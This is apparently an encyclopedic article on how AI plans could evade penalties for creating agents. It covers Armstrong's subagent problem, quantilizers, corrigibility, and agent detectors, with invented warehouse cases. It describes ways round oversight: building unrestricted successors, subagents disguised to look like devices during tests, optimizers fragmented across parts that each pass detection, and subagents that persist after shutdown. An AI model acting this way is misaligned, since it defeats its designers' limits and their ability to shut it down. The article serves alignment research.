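# How plans can evade penalties on creating agents by fragmenting or disguising subagents

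## What an agent-creation penalty is and why subagents are hard to define

An agent-creation penalty is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that choose among plans. The system scores each plan by how well it would do the task, and the safeguard lowers the score of any plan that would create a new agent. This is meant to stop a deliberately limited AI from getting around its limits by building a system that lacks them. A subagent is any system that an AI's plan creates or recruits and that then pursues a goal by its own choices. The safeguard can work only as well as its detector, the rule or test that decides which plans contain a subagent.

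The idea of penalizing an AI for creating agents comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Most of the writing on such penalties is in forum posts and a few theory papers, and it relies largely on thought experiments.

### Limits that a second system does not share

Stuart Armstrong (2015) gave the standard examples in *The subagent problem is really hard*. Suppose designers tell an AI to achieve some goal X using only a certain number of computer cycles. The AI can technically comply by using those cycles to write a second program that pursues X without a limit. A cap on energy use fails in the same way. Boxing an AI fails too, because an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and has no other channel to the world, can stay in its box while it plans for an unboxed copy of itself. Switching off the original AI achieves little once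 such a copy is running, because even an AI with a motive to shut itself down may have no motive to shut down what it built.

Armstrong claims that creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea for an AI, whatever that motivation is, provided it can build them within its restrictions. A commenter on the post added that the AI must also be able to make subagents that reliably share its aims. Humans have powerful minds but have so far found this very hard, the commenter argued, so an AI might be capable in many ways and still be unable to make a successor worth having. Another commenter replied that people would do much better if they could copy and edit their own brains, as a program may be able to do with its code.

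Research on shutdown has faced the same problem. *Human Control* (2023) reviews algorithms for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown from human operators. In 2015, Soares and colleagues required that any agents a corrigible system creates also be corrigible. The earliest algorithm, "utility indifference", gives the AI a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown instruction, so that it has no reason to resist. But it also gives the AI no reason to avoid building subagents that would resist. A later variant, causal indifference, handles subagents better but does not give the AI an incentive to keep the human properly informed.

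### Mild optimizers and the temptation to delegate

A natural response is to make the AI less driven. A mild optimizer looks for good plans rather than the best possible one. The wiki page *Mild optimization* describes an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops.

The simplest candidate is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold. Utility is a number for how well an outcome meets the goal, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer can easily clear its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, a system that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. He reasoned that expected utility is at least as high in a world that contains a maximizer as in the same world with a satisficer in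 its place, because the maximizer never makes a worse decision than the satisficer and sometimes makes a better one. If the task needs a complicated strategy and becoming a maximizer is simple, the satisficer can reach its threshold more easily by becoming one. Commenters added that a satisficer that cannot rewrite its own code could build the maximizer as a separate machine, which might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target.

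Armstrong made an exception for worlds where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. An agent-creation penalty can be read as an attempt to build a similar exception into the AI's own scoring.

One commenter thought the argument was unfair to satisficers. If the utility function itself gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, the commenter argued, a satisficer has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximizer with a bounded utility function. In the car example, where utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, such a maximizer still prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and it can go to extreme lengths for the difference. A true satisficer would accept either plan. But it would also accept a plan to build a maximizer, and its definition does not determine which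 acceptable plan it takes.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes a random choice among plans. It starts from a probability distribution over plans, called the base distribution, which might weight each plan by how likely a human would be to carry it out. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that returns a random action from the top q proportion of the base distribution, sorted by expected utility.

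Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is choosing among 100 plans for running a warehouse, all equally probable in the base distribution. It ranks the plans by utility, keeps the best ten and picks one of those at random. Suppose also that two of the 100 plans consist of building an unrestricted maximizer and putting it in charge, and that both rank in the top ten because a maximizer would run the warehouse very efficiently by the measure in use. The quantilizer would then pick one of these two plans 20% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw from all 100.

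So a quantilizer can choose mildly and still pick a plan that is not mild. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Taylor's work, addresses this objection. It grants that building a maximizer is an effective way to satisfice, but says it is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if its base distribution treats such delegation as "bizarre", which in the example would mean giving the two plans a tiny initial probability instead of 2% (a later section works out the bound). The condition is hard to meet because people delegate all the time, and *Mild optimization* remarks that a sufficiently advanced human would at some point get lazy and build an AI to do the work.

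The property at stake is reflective stability, which here means that a system does not follow plans that undo its own safeguards, for example by building an unrestricted successor. *Mild optimization* calls reflective stability the key subproblem of mild optimization and distinguishes it from reflective consistency. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of its own way of choosing, but it is not reflectively stable because it also approves of a maximizer's. Randomizing over plans is a safeguard against pushing any one measure too far, but a plan that hands the job to a successor that doesn't randomize removes that safeguard.

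### The penalty as a formula

If the base distribution does not make agent-building plans rare enough by itself, the designers can try to push them down the ranking:

score(plan) = utility(plan) − w × A(plan)

Here A is the detected-agent cost, which is the detector's output for the plan, and w is a weight that sets how much A matters. The formula is schematic and doesn't specify whether A is yes-or-no or a matter of degree, what units it has, or whether the detector examines the plan's text, a simulation of its results, or the finished machine.

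If w is small, a plan that builds a very capable maximizer may still have enough utility after the penalty to rank near the top. Raising w fixes this, but it also increases the penalty on plans wrongly flagged as creating agents. *Mild optimization* gives a reason to expect many borderline cases. A thermostat forces one part of the world to stay at a certain temperature, and many arrangements lie between a thermostat and a full subagent. The same page allows that building a second mild optimizer might count as mild, but a flat penalty on every new agent would apply to that plan too.

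No value of w penalizes a plan whose agent the detector misses, because A is zero for that plan and so w times A is zero too. In the warehouse example, suppose the detector flags one of the two maximizer-building plans and misses the other. A large w pushes the flagged plan out of the top ten, the harmless plan in eleventh place moves up, and the chance of getting a maximizer falls from 20% to 10%. Raising w further doesn't reduce that chance. The miss rate, the share of agent-creating plans that the detector fails to flag, is one half here, and only a better detector can lower it.

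### Why "subagent" resists definition

A better detector would seem to need a definition of a subagent. Armstrong thought subagents were almost impossible to define, and he used a series of awkward cases to argue this in *The subagent problem is really hard*.

It is hard to say whether a corporation is a subagent, because it pursues goals and makes choices but consists of people who were already agents. A thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and communicate occasionally are also hard to classify, since each piece may be trivial and nothing in their physical arrangement shows where the system ends. An AI that hires or seduces a person has built nothing, yet that person now acts for its goal, so the definition of a subagent used here covers recruiting as well as creating. A virulent meme could recruit a whole population in the same way. Armstrong's oddest case is a pile of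 rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. Examining the rocks doesn't settle the matter, because whether they compute anything depends on how an observer interprets the water's path.

A test for a compact, newly built machine with a planning module would miss all of these cases, but a test broad enough to include the corporation, the meme and the rocks would probably flag nearly every plan that affects people. The penalty would then no longer separate dangerous plans from ordinary ones.

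The best definition Armstrong had found identifies subagents by their behaviour rather than their physical form. It describes them as reactive intelligences with planning abilities, whose presence shows when chance events that should have large effects on the future have only small ones. For example, a meteor on course for Earth would normally change a great deal, but a capable agent would divert it and the future would go on much as before. This definition is useful because it would apply equally to silicon, a company or wet rocks.

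Armstrong then gave two reasons to distrust this test. First, he predicted that if designers defined subagents by their reactivity, the AI would program its subagents not to behave reactively in whatever sense the definition used. Second, something else in the environment could reverse the test's results. Suppose an alien agent on an asteroid will optimize the solar system if and only if it finds no subagent on Earth. Events would then appear to be steered in exactly the worlds where the AI had built no subagent. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a behavioural test depends on assumptions about everything else in the environment.

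In January 2016 Armstrong generalized the prediction, arguing that an imperfect definition of a subagent encourages an AI to build one that the definition does not cover. He illustrated this with a rule that does not mention agents. Suppose designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence end if the AI stops, so that nothing can continue pursuing its goal. The AI then has a motive to create powerful subagents that would carefully reverse their earlier influence if anyone destroyed the original AI. This would satisfy the rule while allowing the subagents to exist for as long as the AI kept running.

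Detection may still be possible, since people recognize many things that they cannot define. Armstrong took a more practical approach in *Agents detecting agents* (2015), where he observed that anyone able to build a dangerous AI can probably also produce examples of agents, and that these examples give a scale for comparing how much difference other agents make. *Detecting agents and subagents* develops a formal test along these lines, and the next section covers such tests. But the awkward cases make it very unlikely that a detector's boundary will fall exactly where its designers wanted it, so a penalty has to work with a definition that has gaps.

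### Fragmenting and disguising

Two of Armstrong's points correspond to different ways a plan can evade the penalty. The thousand pieces of code suggest a fragmented plan, whose optimizer is spread over components that each pass the detector. The subagents programmed not to look reactive are disguised subagents, which behave like devices under the conditions in which the detector tests them. A device here is a system, such as the thermostat, that is best described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs rather than by a goal it pursues.

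In the warehouse, a fragmented plan might install several hundred small scripts. Each follows a fixed rule for one shelf or one supplier, and together they steer stock, prices and staffing towards a target that appears in none of them. A disguised subagent might be a single scheduling box that prints the same timetable in every trial and starts planning only when real orders arrive. Both cases are invented. The detector misses the scripts because it examines each one separately. Examining them together might expose the optimizer, but testing each script for longer would reveal nothing new. The scheduling box is already the right object to examine, but the designers need to test it under other conditions. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) shows how subagents can undermine a related kind of penalty, and the section on disguise discusses his small grid-world example.

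A plan can do both. In the broad sense, an evasive plan is any plan that creates an optimizer and that the detector does not flag, whether or not anyone meant the plan to escape detection.

### Searching for a gap and sampling one

Armstrong predicts that subagents "would be programmed" to avoid the definition, which implies that whoever or whatever programs them takes the definition into account. A planner that searches hard for the highest score might do this. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains that if designers add a penalty that covers the best plan, the next-best plan is often a similar one that does not trigger the penalty. In the page's running example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize "the AI administers heroin", the AI turns to building an external system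 that will administer it instead. A penalty on creating such systems invites the same kind of workaround.

Arbital lists three preconditions for this pattern. The system must be searching by some criterion that both X and its neighbours satisfy. The domain must also have too many possibilities for anyone to list the neighbours. Nobody can check every arrangement of matter that works almost like an agent, whereas a programmer can check every square in tic-tac-toe and be sure that no other square plays almost like the centre. Finally, the system must lack a complete specification of what its designers value, since otherwise it would reject the bad neighbours without any patch. A commenter on the page accepted the reasoning and went further, saying that maximizing a goal minus an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed" as a design and that sensible developers would not try it.

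A quantilizer meets the second and third preconditions as fully as a maximizer, but largely avoids the first. Although it ranks plans by score, it samples from plans already in the base distribution rather than searching through variants of a blocked plan until one avoids the penalty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, while selecting as hard as possible by a faulty criterion could yield only bad apples. *Mild optimization* makes the same case for penalties with a subtle flaw, since a system that puts less optimization pressure on the penalty is less likely to break it.

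Armstrong's argument therefore does not apply to mild optimizers without modification. A searching planner will probably find a gap in the penalty if its search is strong enough, so the gap's existence is most of the problem. With a sampling planner, the risk also depends on how much of the base distribution consists of plans that exploit the gap and how well those plans score.

The penalty still selects for evasion even if the system doesn't intend to evade it. In the warehouse example, two plans built a maximizer, and nobody designed either one to escape the detector. The detector caught one and missed the other, so the only maximizer-building plan left in the top ten was one that evaded detection.

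The line between searching and sampling also blurs as q shrinks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a quantilizer with q = 0 is a utility maximizer, and that one can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many plans from a trained model and keeping the best. The more plans one draws, the more this resembles a search. The base distribution can also introduce searching. The same post warns that if the base distribution is a model trained on human writing, heavy sampling may turn up the kind of plan a deceptive AI posing as a capable human would write. The quantilizer could then pick a plan that already exploits a gap, even though it didn't search for one itself.

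## How a detector decides that a plan builds an agent

An agent-creation penalty has to score a plan before anyone carries it out, but tests for agency examine how a particular system behaves or works inside. Designers make a choice at each of the five steps from a plan to the detected-agent cost A. The warehouse cases below are again invented.

1. Predict what the plan produces. A plan may only say "hire a contractor to automate scheduling", so the detector needs a forecast of what would then be running in the warehouse. The designers choose the model that makes this forecast and how much detail it includes.
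2. Draw boundaries around candidate systems. The forecast will contain programs, machines, staff and suppliers, and the designers choose which groupings to test. They cannot test them all, since a set of 300 scripts has about 2 × 10^90 subsets.
3. Choose inputs and a time window. A scheduling program may do one thing with a normal week's orders and another during a strike. The designers choose the situations in which to observe each candidate, and for how long.
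4. Test each candidate. The designers choose the test, along with whatever it takes for granted, such as a list of goals that an agent might have.
5. Turn the results into a cost. Suppose two candidates each have a 40% probability of being an agent. A rule that counts only candidates above 50% gives a cost of 0, a rule that takes the highest probability gives 0.4, and a rule that adds the probabilities gives 0.8. The designers also choose whether to subtract agents that would exist anyway, such as the warehouse's staff.

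Most of the formal work concerns the fourth step. A later section covers Armstrong's own test, which measures how much difference a possible agent makes to the world, alongside the costs based on influence. The two detectors described here are designed to identify agency itself, one from behaviour and the other from causal experiments.

### Comparing two explanations of behaviour

The behavioural detector starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some systems, such as a falling stone, from physical laws, and others, such as an animal, from what they seem to want. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a statistical comparison. It describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, and the detector tests which description better explains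 what the system did.

In their informal examples, the "better" description is the simpler one. Describing the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo as a device would take mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is much shorter. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

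To make the comparison exact, the detector holds a large collection of possible devices. Each device d assigns some probability to the outputs that the system produced, given the inputs it received, and each has a prior weight w_d. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture:

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ_d w_d × d(outputs | inputs)

The agent mixture is a similar average over goals:

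M_g(outputs | inputs) = Σ_u w_u × π_u(outputs | inputs)

Here u is a goal and π_u is the behaviour one would expect from a roughly rational agent with that goal. Working out π_u requires a model of the environment, because a move that serves a goal in one environment may be useless in another.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, one half each, and assume that nothing else could have produced the behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the system is an agent, and the two halves cancel:

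P(agent | outputs, inputs) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The result lies between 0 and 1, so a penalty could use it directly as A for a single candidate.

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simple maze made of squares, where a triangle moved up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contained four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. To allow for mistakes, an agent in the mixture took a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the mixture averaged over values of ε from 0 to 1.

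A device in this world senses only the kind of square it is facing (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one of the four moves to each context, so there are 4^24 such tables, on the order of 10^14. As with agents, the mixture also included devices that sometimes depart from their table.

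The device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4 the first time a context comes up. If the system makes the same move whenever that context recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7. A system that repeats itself in a few contexts therefore soon becomes easy to predict as a device. The agent mixture instead gives higher probability to steady progress towards a goal. If a system makes the single best move towards one balloon 20 times in a row, the whole sequence has a probability of 1/21 under that goal, compared with about one in a trillion under random movement.

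The table shows Orseau and colleagues' results for six paths. The middle columns are negative log likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
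| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.999 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.001 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 0.999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The detector's results match intuition in every case. It even classifies the inefficient trip to the blue balloon as goal-directed, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. But each case is a single path that an experimenter could dictate move by move, and nobody had built an agent for the detector to find. The cases show how the formula works, but they don't measure how often the detector misses an agent.

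The path that switches balloons also shows how much the detector's classification depends on the list of agents. The figure of 30.30 comes from an agent mixture that lets an agent change its goal along the way. If agents can't change goals, the figure is 92.14, far worse than the device's 64.49, so the detector would have classified the same path as a device's. An agent heading for a fifth target that isn't on the list could presumably avoid detection in the same way.

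The equal prior matters too, though less when the evidence is strong. The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 944 times as likely if the candidate is an agent as if it is not. If the designers thought that only one candidate in a hundred was an agent, the posterior would fall from 99.9% to about 90%.

Outside a toy maze, someone has to choose which devices and goals the detector considers. Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable device and weighting each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so that simpler devices count for more. But one of those devices is a general program for simulating agents. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program to the description, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. They also consider penalising devices for computing time, but the scheme doesn't penalise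 agents for planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest handicapping agents, for example by doubling the length penalty on goals. The paper doesn't derive the size of this handicap, and a penalty on creating agents that used this detector would depend on it.

### Changing the world and watching for a response

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach as a test of whether a goal compresses a system's behaviour, and raises two objections to it. One is that the test fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. If the system makes a single choice between left and right, "go right" is already about as short as a description can be, so no goal will shorten it.

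The other objection is that the test is based only on what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves ideally for reducing the flow of water, so the test might count it as an agent, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Designers could partly answer this by observing the rock in pipes of several widths, since the behavioural formula would take that evidence into account, but the formula doesn't specify which variations to try.

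Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates this with a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

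Watching the mouse go right proves little, because a clockwork mouse might do the same. The causal test therefore changes the mouse's environment. Each of the variables D, X and U has a mechanism that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X contains the slip probability, and the mechanism of U contains the location of the cheese. If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, going left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change switches to left. If the experimenter instead keeps q at 0.9 and makes the floor so slippery that p = 0.25, left is again the better choice, and the mouse switches to it. The mouse's policy responds to the mechanisms of both X and U, whereas a clockwork mouse would keep going right.

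Two further interventions show what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so there is no such link to cut for U, and the response to the cheese's location counts as a response to something the mouse values for its own sake.
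- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops responding to the cheese's location as well, which confirms that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues call a link between mechanisms "terminal" if it passes both of these checks. Their algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal link leads out of its mechanism. Here it finds one decision, D, and one utility, U, even though its input did not specify that the mouse wanted cheese.

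The procedure depends on the mouse knowing about each change. An experimenter can change the ice for a long series of trials and let the mouse learn, but full precision would require infinitely many trials. The proof that the algorithm finds the right structure also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, and that each agent's decisions affect its own utility by a path that does not run through another agent's choice of policy.

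Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the assumption about influence fails. One agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can still benefit from its policy by changing how the second one behaves, but the algorithm labels its decision as a chance event, so a penalty that relied on the algorithm would miss that agent. In another example, a human and a robot share a utility, and the algorithm identifies only one agent. Their model of an actor-critic system, a learning system with one part that acts and another that evaluates, shows that the number of agents can also depend on how finely one divides a system, which matters for fragmented plans.

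### Who divides the variables?

The variables in the mouse example are already labelled, unlike those in a real warehouse. In a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), the Alignment Forum post by zac_kenton that announced the work, Ryan Carey objected that the test presupposes a division between mechanisms and ordinary variables. To apply it to a physical system, one would have to know which part of the system counts as its policy, and which of the things that shape the policy represent the system's influence on the world.

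Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and he thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way of identifying them.

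Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replied that a natural division appears when a system plays the same game repeatedly. He pointed to an appendix that works through a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The option and the reward in a given round are ordinary variables, and the rules that produce them in every round are mechanisms. The program's policy, its rule for picking an option, depends in the second round on what happened in the first. Leaving the first round's events out of the graph and merging the mechanisms of the two rounds leaves an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the program's policy. The causal test looks for this arrow, which appears without anyone adding it by hand.

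Everitt answered that people would have evolved a different reflex in other surroundings, so the agency behind the reflex is evolution's. He said a thermostat likewise gets its agency from the people who designed it. He hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

The appendix's answer works well for systems that act many times under stable rules, but less well for a subagent that a plan builds for one decisive action. Designers could run the subagent repeatedly in simulation, but they would have to decide what it remembers between runs, and a system that remembers nothing can't show that it would have adapted. Everitt's answer about the reflex also moves the problem, because designers must now decide whether the boundary around a candidate includes the process that created it. This choice largely determines how the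 definition treats thermostats and frozen policies (trained decision rules that no longer learn), which are covered in a separate section.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In reply to a commenter, Kenton estimated that the method's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This seems optimistic for the basic algorithm in the paper, which examines each pair of variables and, for each pair, may have to go through every combination of values of all the others. With yes-or-no variables, the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones where the method would take too much computation. He expected that this would not change whether the method finds any agency at all, but he had no results to support this, and according to the paper, the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether agents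 are discovered. Everitt thought the work was valuable mainly for clarifying concepts and considered it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist, but a penalty cannot work without one.

### A measure with degrees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that is practical to run, at least on small problems, and that gives a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

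In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can tell where it is, and there is no ice. For every success rate that a cheese-seeking mouse might have, the method constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it. It then keeps whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse:

MEG = average log probability under the best goal-based prediction − average log probability under random choice

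If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the two terms are −0.50 and −0.69, and MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. If nobody knows the goal, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the system towards the cliff. They first tested policies that act at random some of the time. As the randomness setting rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. When they used a neural network to search for any utility function that fitted, the scores were higher but also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09.

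A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, while the policy remained optimal. MEG for the true reward dropped from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization because many policies would succeed. When the utility function was unknown, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it had a narrower, harder goal.

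The score found by search is only a lower bound on the true score. With the one-square goal, the neural network reached 34.3 on average, but the true reward function alone scored 37.8. A penalty based on this search would therefore tend to undercount agency.

Unlike the causal detector, MEG resolves part of Carey's objection. MacDermott and colleagues show that the mouse's world can be described with or without separate mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions. MEG has the same value in both. But MEG doesn't use the interventions that let the causal detector distinguish an adaptive system from one that is optimal by accident. It measures behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early move takes them to different parts of the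 environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix this, but leave it for later work.

The measure also helps determine how long a detector should watch a system. If a set of variables carries all of a system's influence on some later outcome, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. So a system working towards next week's stock levels should also look goal-directed towards the variables that carry its influence tomorrow, and a detector does not need to watch indefinitely. This holds only if the detector measures all of those variables.

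Designers who use a graded score must still decide what counts as high. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to about 69 for a hundred. A fixed threshold would therefore treat a mildly purposeful program that makes many decisions more severely than a fully purposeful one that makes only one. Dividing the score by the number of decisions would remove that effect, but a system could then lower its score by adding many random choices to a few important ones.

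### Dependence on the frame

Any of these tests can give a different answer when the modeller describes the same system with different variables. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is a certain thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, but a penalty would treat the thermometer as a possible agent only under the one that omits the blueprint.

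MEG scores also depend on which variables one measures goal-directedness towards. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if those variables are its own actions, since some utility function always rewards exactly those actions. A policy can score close to zero if it pursues a variable nobody thought to measure.

For Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, this is a feature of agency itself and not a defect of particular tests. They argue that any judgment about agency requires four commitments, which together make up a reference frame:

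- a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A person holding a stick can reasonably count as one system with the stick or without it.
- a set of causal variables, used to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions.
- a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without one, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C.
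- a standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to future work, but their list closely matches the choices in the penalty's five steps. Frame-dependence is a problem for the penalty because the designers have to fix the frame before they see the plans, and a frame that reveals the agent in one plan may hide it in the next. If one frame suited every plan, the designers could choose it once and apply it consistently.

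Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MEG and similarly conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine a mouse in a maze where the cheese has become a black hole, so that every route ends in the same place and random movement is indistinguishable from pursuit. They also ask how a test could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular cheese, or wants it now. If two mice respond to each other, the causal graph contains loops, and the methods for handling them become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

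The question about kinds of cheese matters less for a penalty than for someone trying to identify a system's goal, because a penalty depends only on whether the system has one. The example with two mice is a more serious problem, because a plan that creates several subagents would probably have them respond to one another, and Rajcic and Søgaard find exact measurement impractical in such cases.

### Looking inside, and counting parts

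Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. They also think behaviour is the wrong evidence, since very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose to bad luck, and the loss reveals little about how that player makes decisions.

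Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems map inputs directly to outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. They claim that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't enough to make it one.

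For a penalty, this would mean testing a candidate's workings instead of its behaviour, which might expose a system that behaves innocently during a trial. But it would also clear any optimizer that follows a fixed rule, however capable. The test would still need a frame, because someone has to decide where a system ends, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when systems sit inside other systems. Their examples put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although "bang-bang" is another name for an on/off controller.

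Other recent definitions work like checklists. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a system as an agent only if it has five elements, at least in part. A system that lacks any one of them may still "optimize", but it does not count as an agent. The distinction may be useful for a theory of agency, but a penalty that adopted it would not apply to a capable optimizer that lacked one element.

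Detectors for today's software agents have a similar gap between the definition and the test. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool for finding unauthorized AI agents on company computers. The paper defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for acting on its environment, such as a browser or the file system. The tool uses a narrower rule, flagging a process as a probable agent if it communicates with a model and has started, directly or through other processes, a shell (a program that executes typed commands). This rule would miss an agent that acted only through a browser, though such an agent would fit the definition.

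## Spreading an optimizer over parts that each pass the test

The behavioural and causal detectors test one candidate system at a time, so a plan can pass by building several simple systems that optimize only in combination.

In an invented example, a warehouse has ten settings that can each be on or off, such as a second loading bay or a night shift, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Every morning a generator lists them all. A predictor, which is a fixed formula, estimates the day's profit from the day's orders and one combination. A comparator takes two combinations and keeps the one with the higher estimate. After 1,023 comparisons one combination remains, and the warehouse uses it that day.

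Picking the best of 1,024 options is 10 bits of selection, because each bit halves the number of options. With ten more settings, the loop would apply 20 bits, but its parts would hardly change. The generator would count higher, the formula would gain some terms, and the comparator would stay the same. A programmer might write the loop this way purely for convenience. A later section considers how common such plans are.

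### Testing the parts and the loop

The behavioural detector would classify the generator as a device, because "list the combinations in order" predicts its output perfectly. It would also classify the predictor as a device if the predictor's formula is short. A large neural network in the same role might be flagged as an agent, because "it tries to estimate profit correctly" could be a shorter description than the millions of numbers that define the network.

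The comparator is harder to classify because, as with a thermostat, "keep the higher number" and "it wants the higher number" are about equally simple descriptions. Its probability of being an agent would therefore be near one half. For it to pass the test, the designers would need something like the handicap on agents that Orseau and colleagues suggested.

The complete loop looks much more like an agent. Suppose the detector models devices as tables that assign a combination to each kind of day, and agents as pursuing one of 1,024 equally weighted goals, including profit. On a kind of day that has not come up before, the tables give the loop's choice a probability of 1/1,024. After one such day the two explanations do about equally well, because the probability that an agent's goal is profit is also 1/1,024. After five such days, the tables give the five choices a combined probability of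 2^−50. The agent explanation includes the 1/1,024 factor for the goal only once, so the odds in its favour exceed 100 billion to one.

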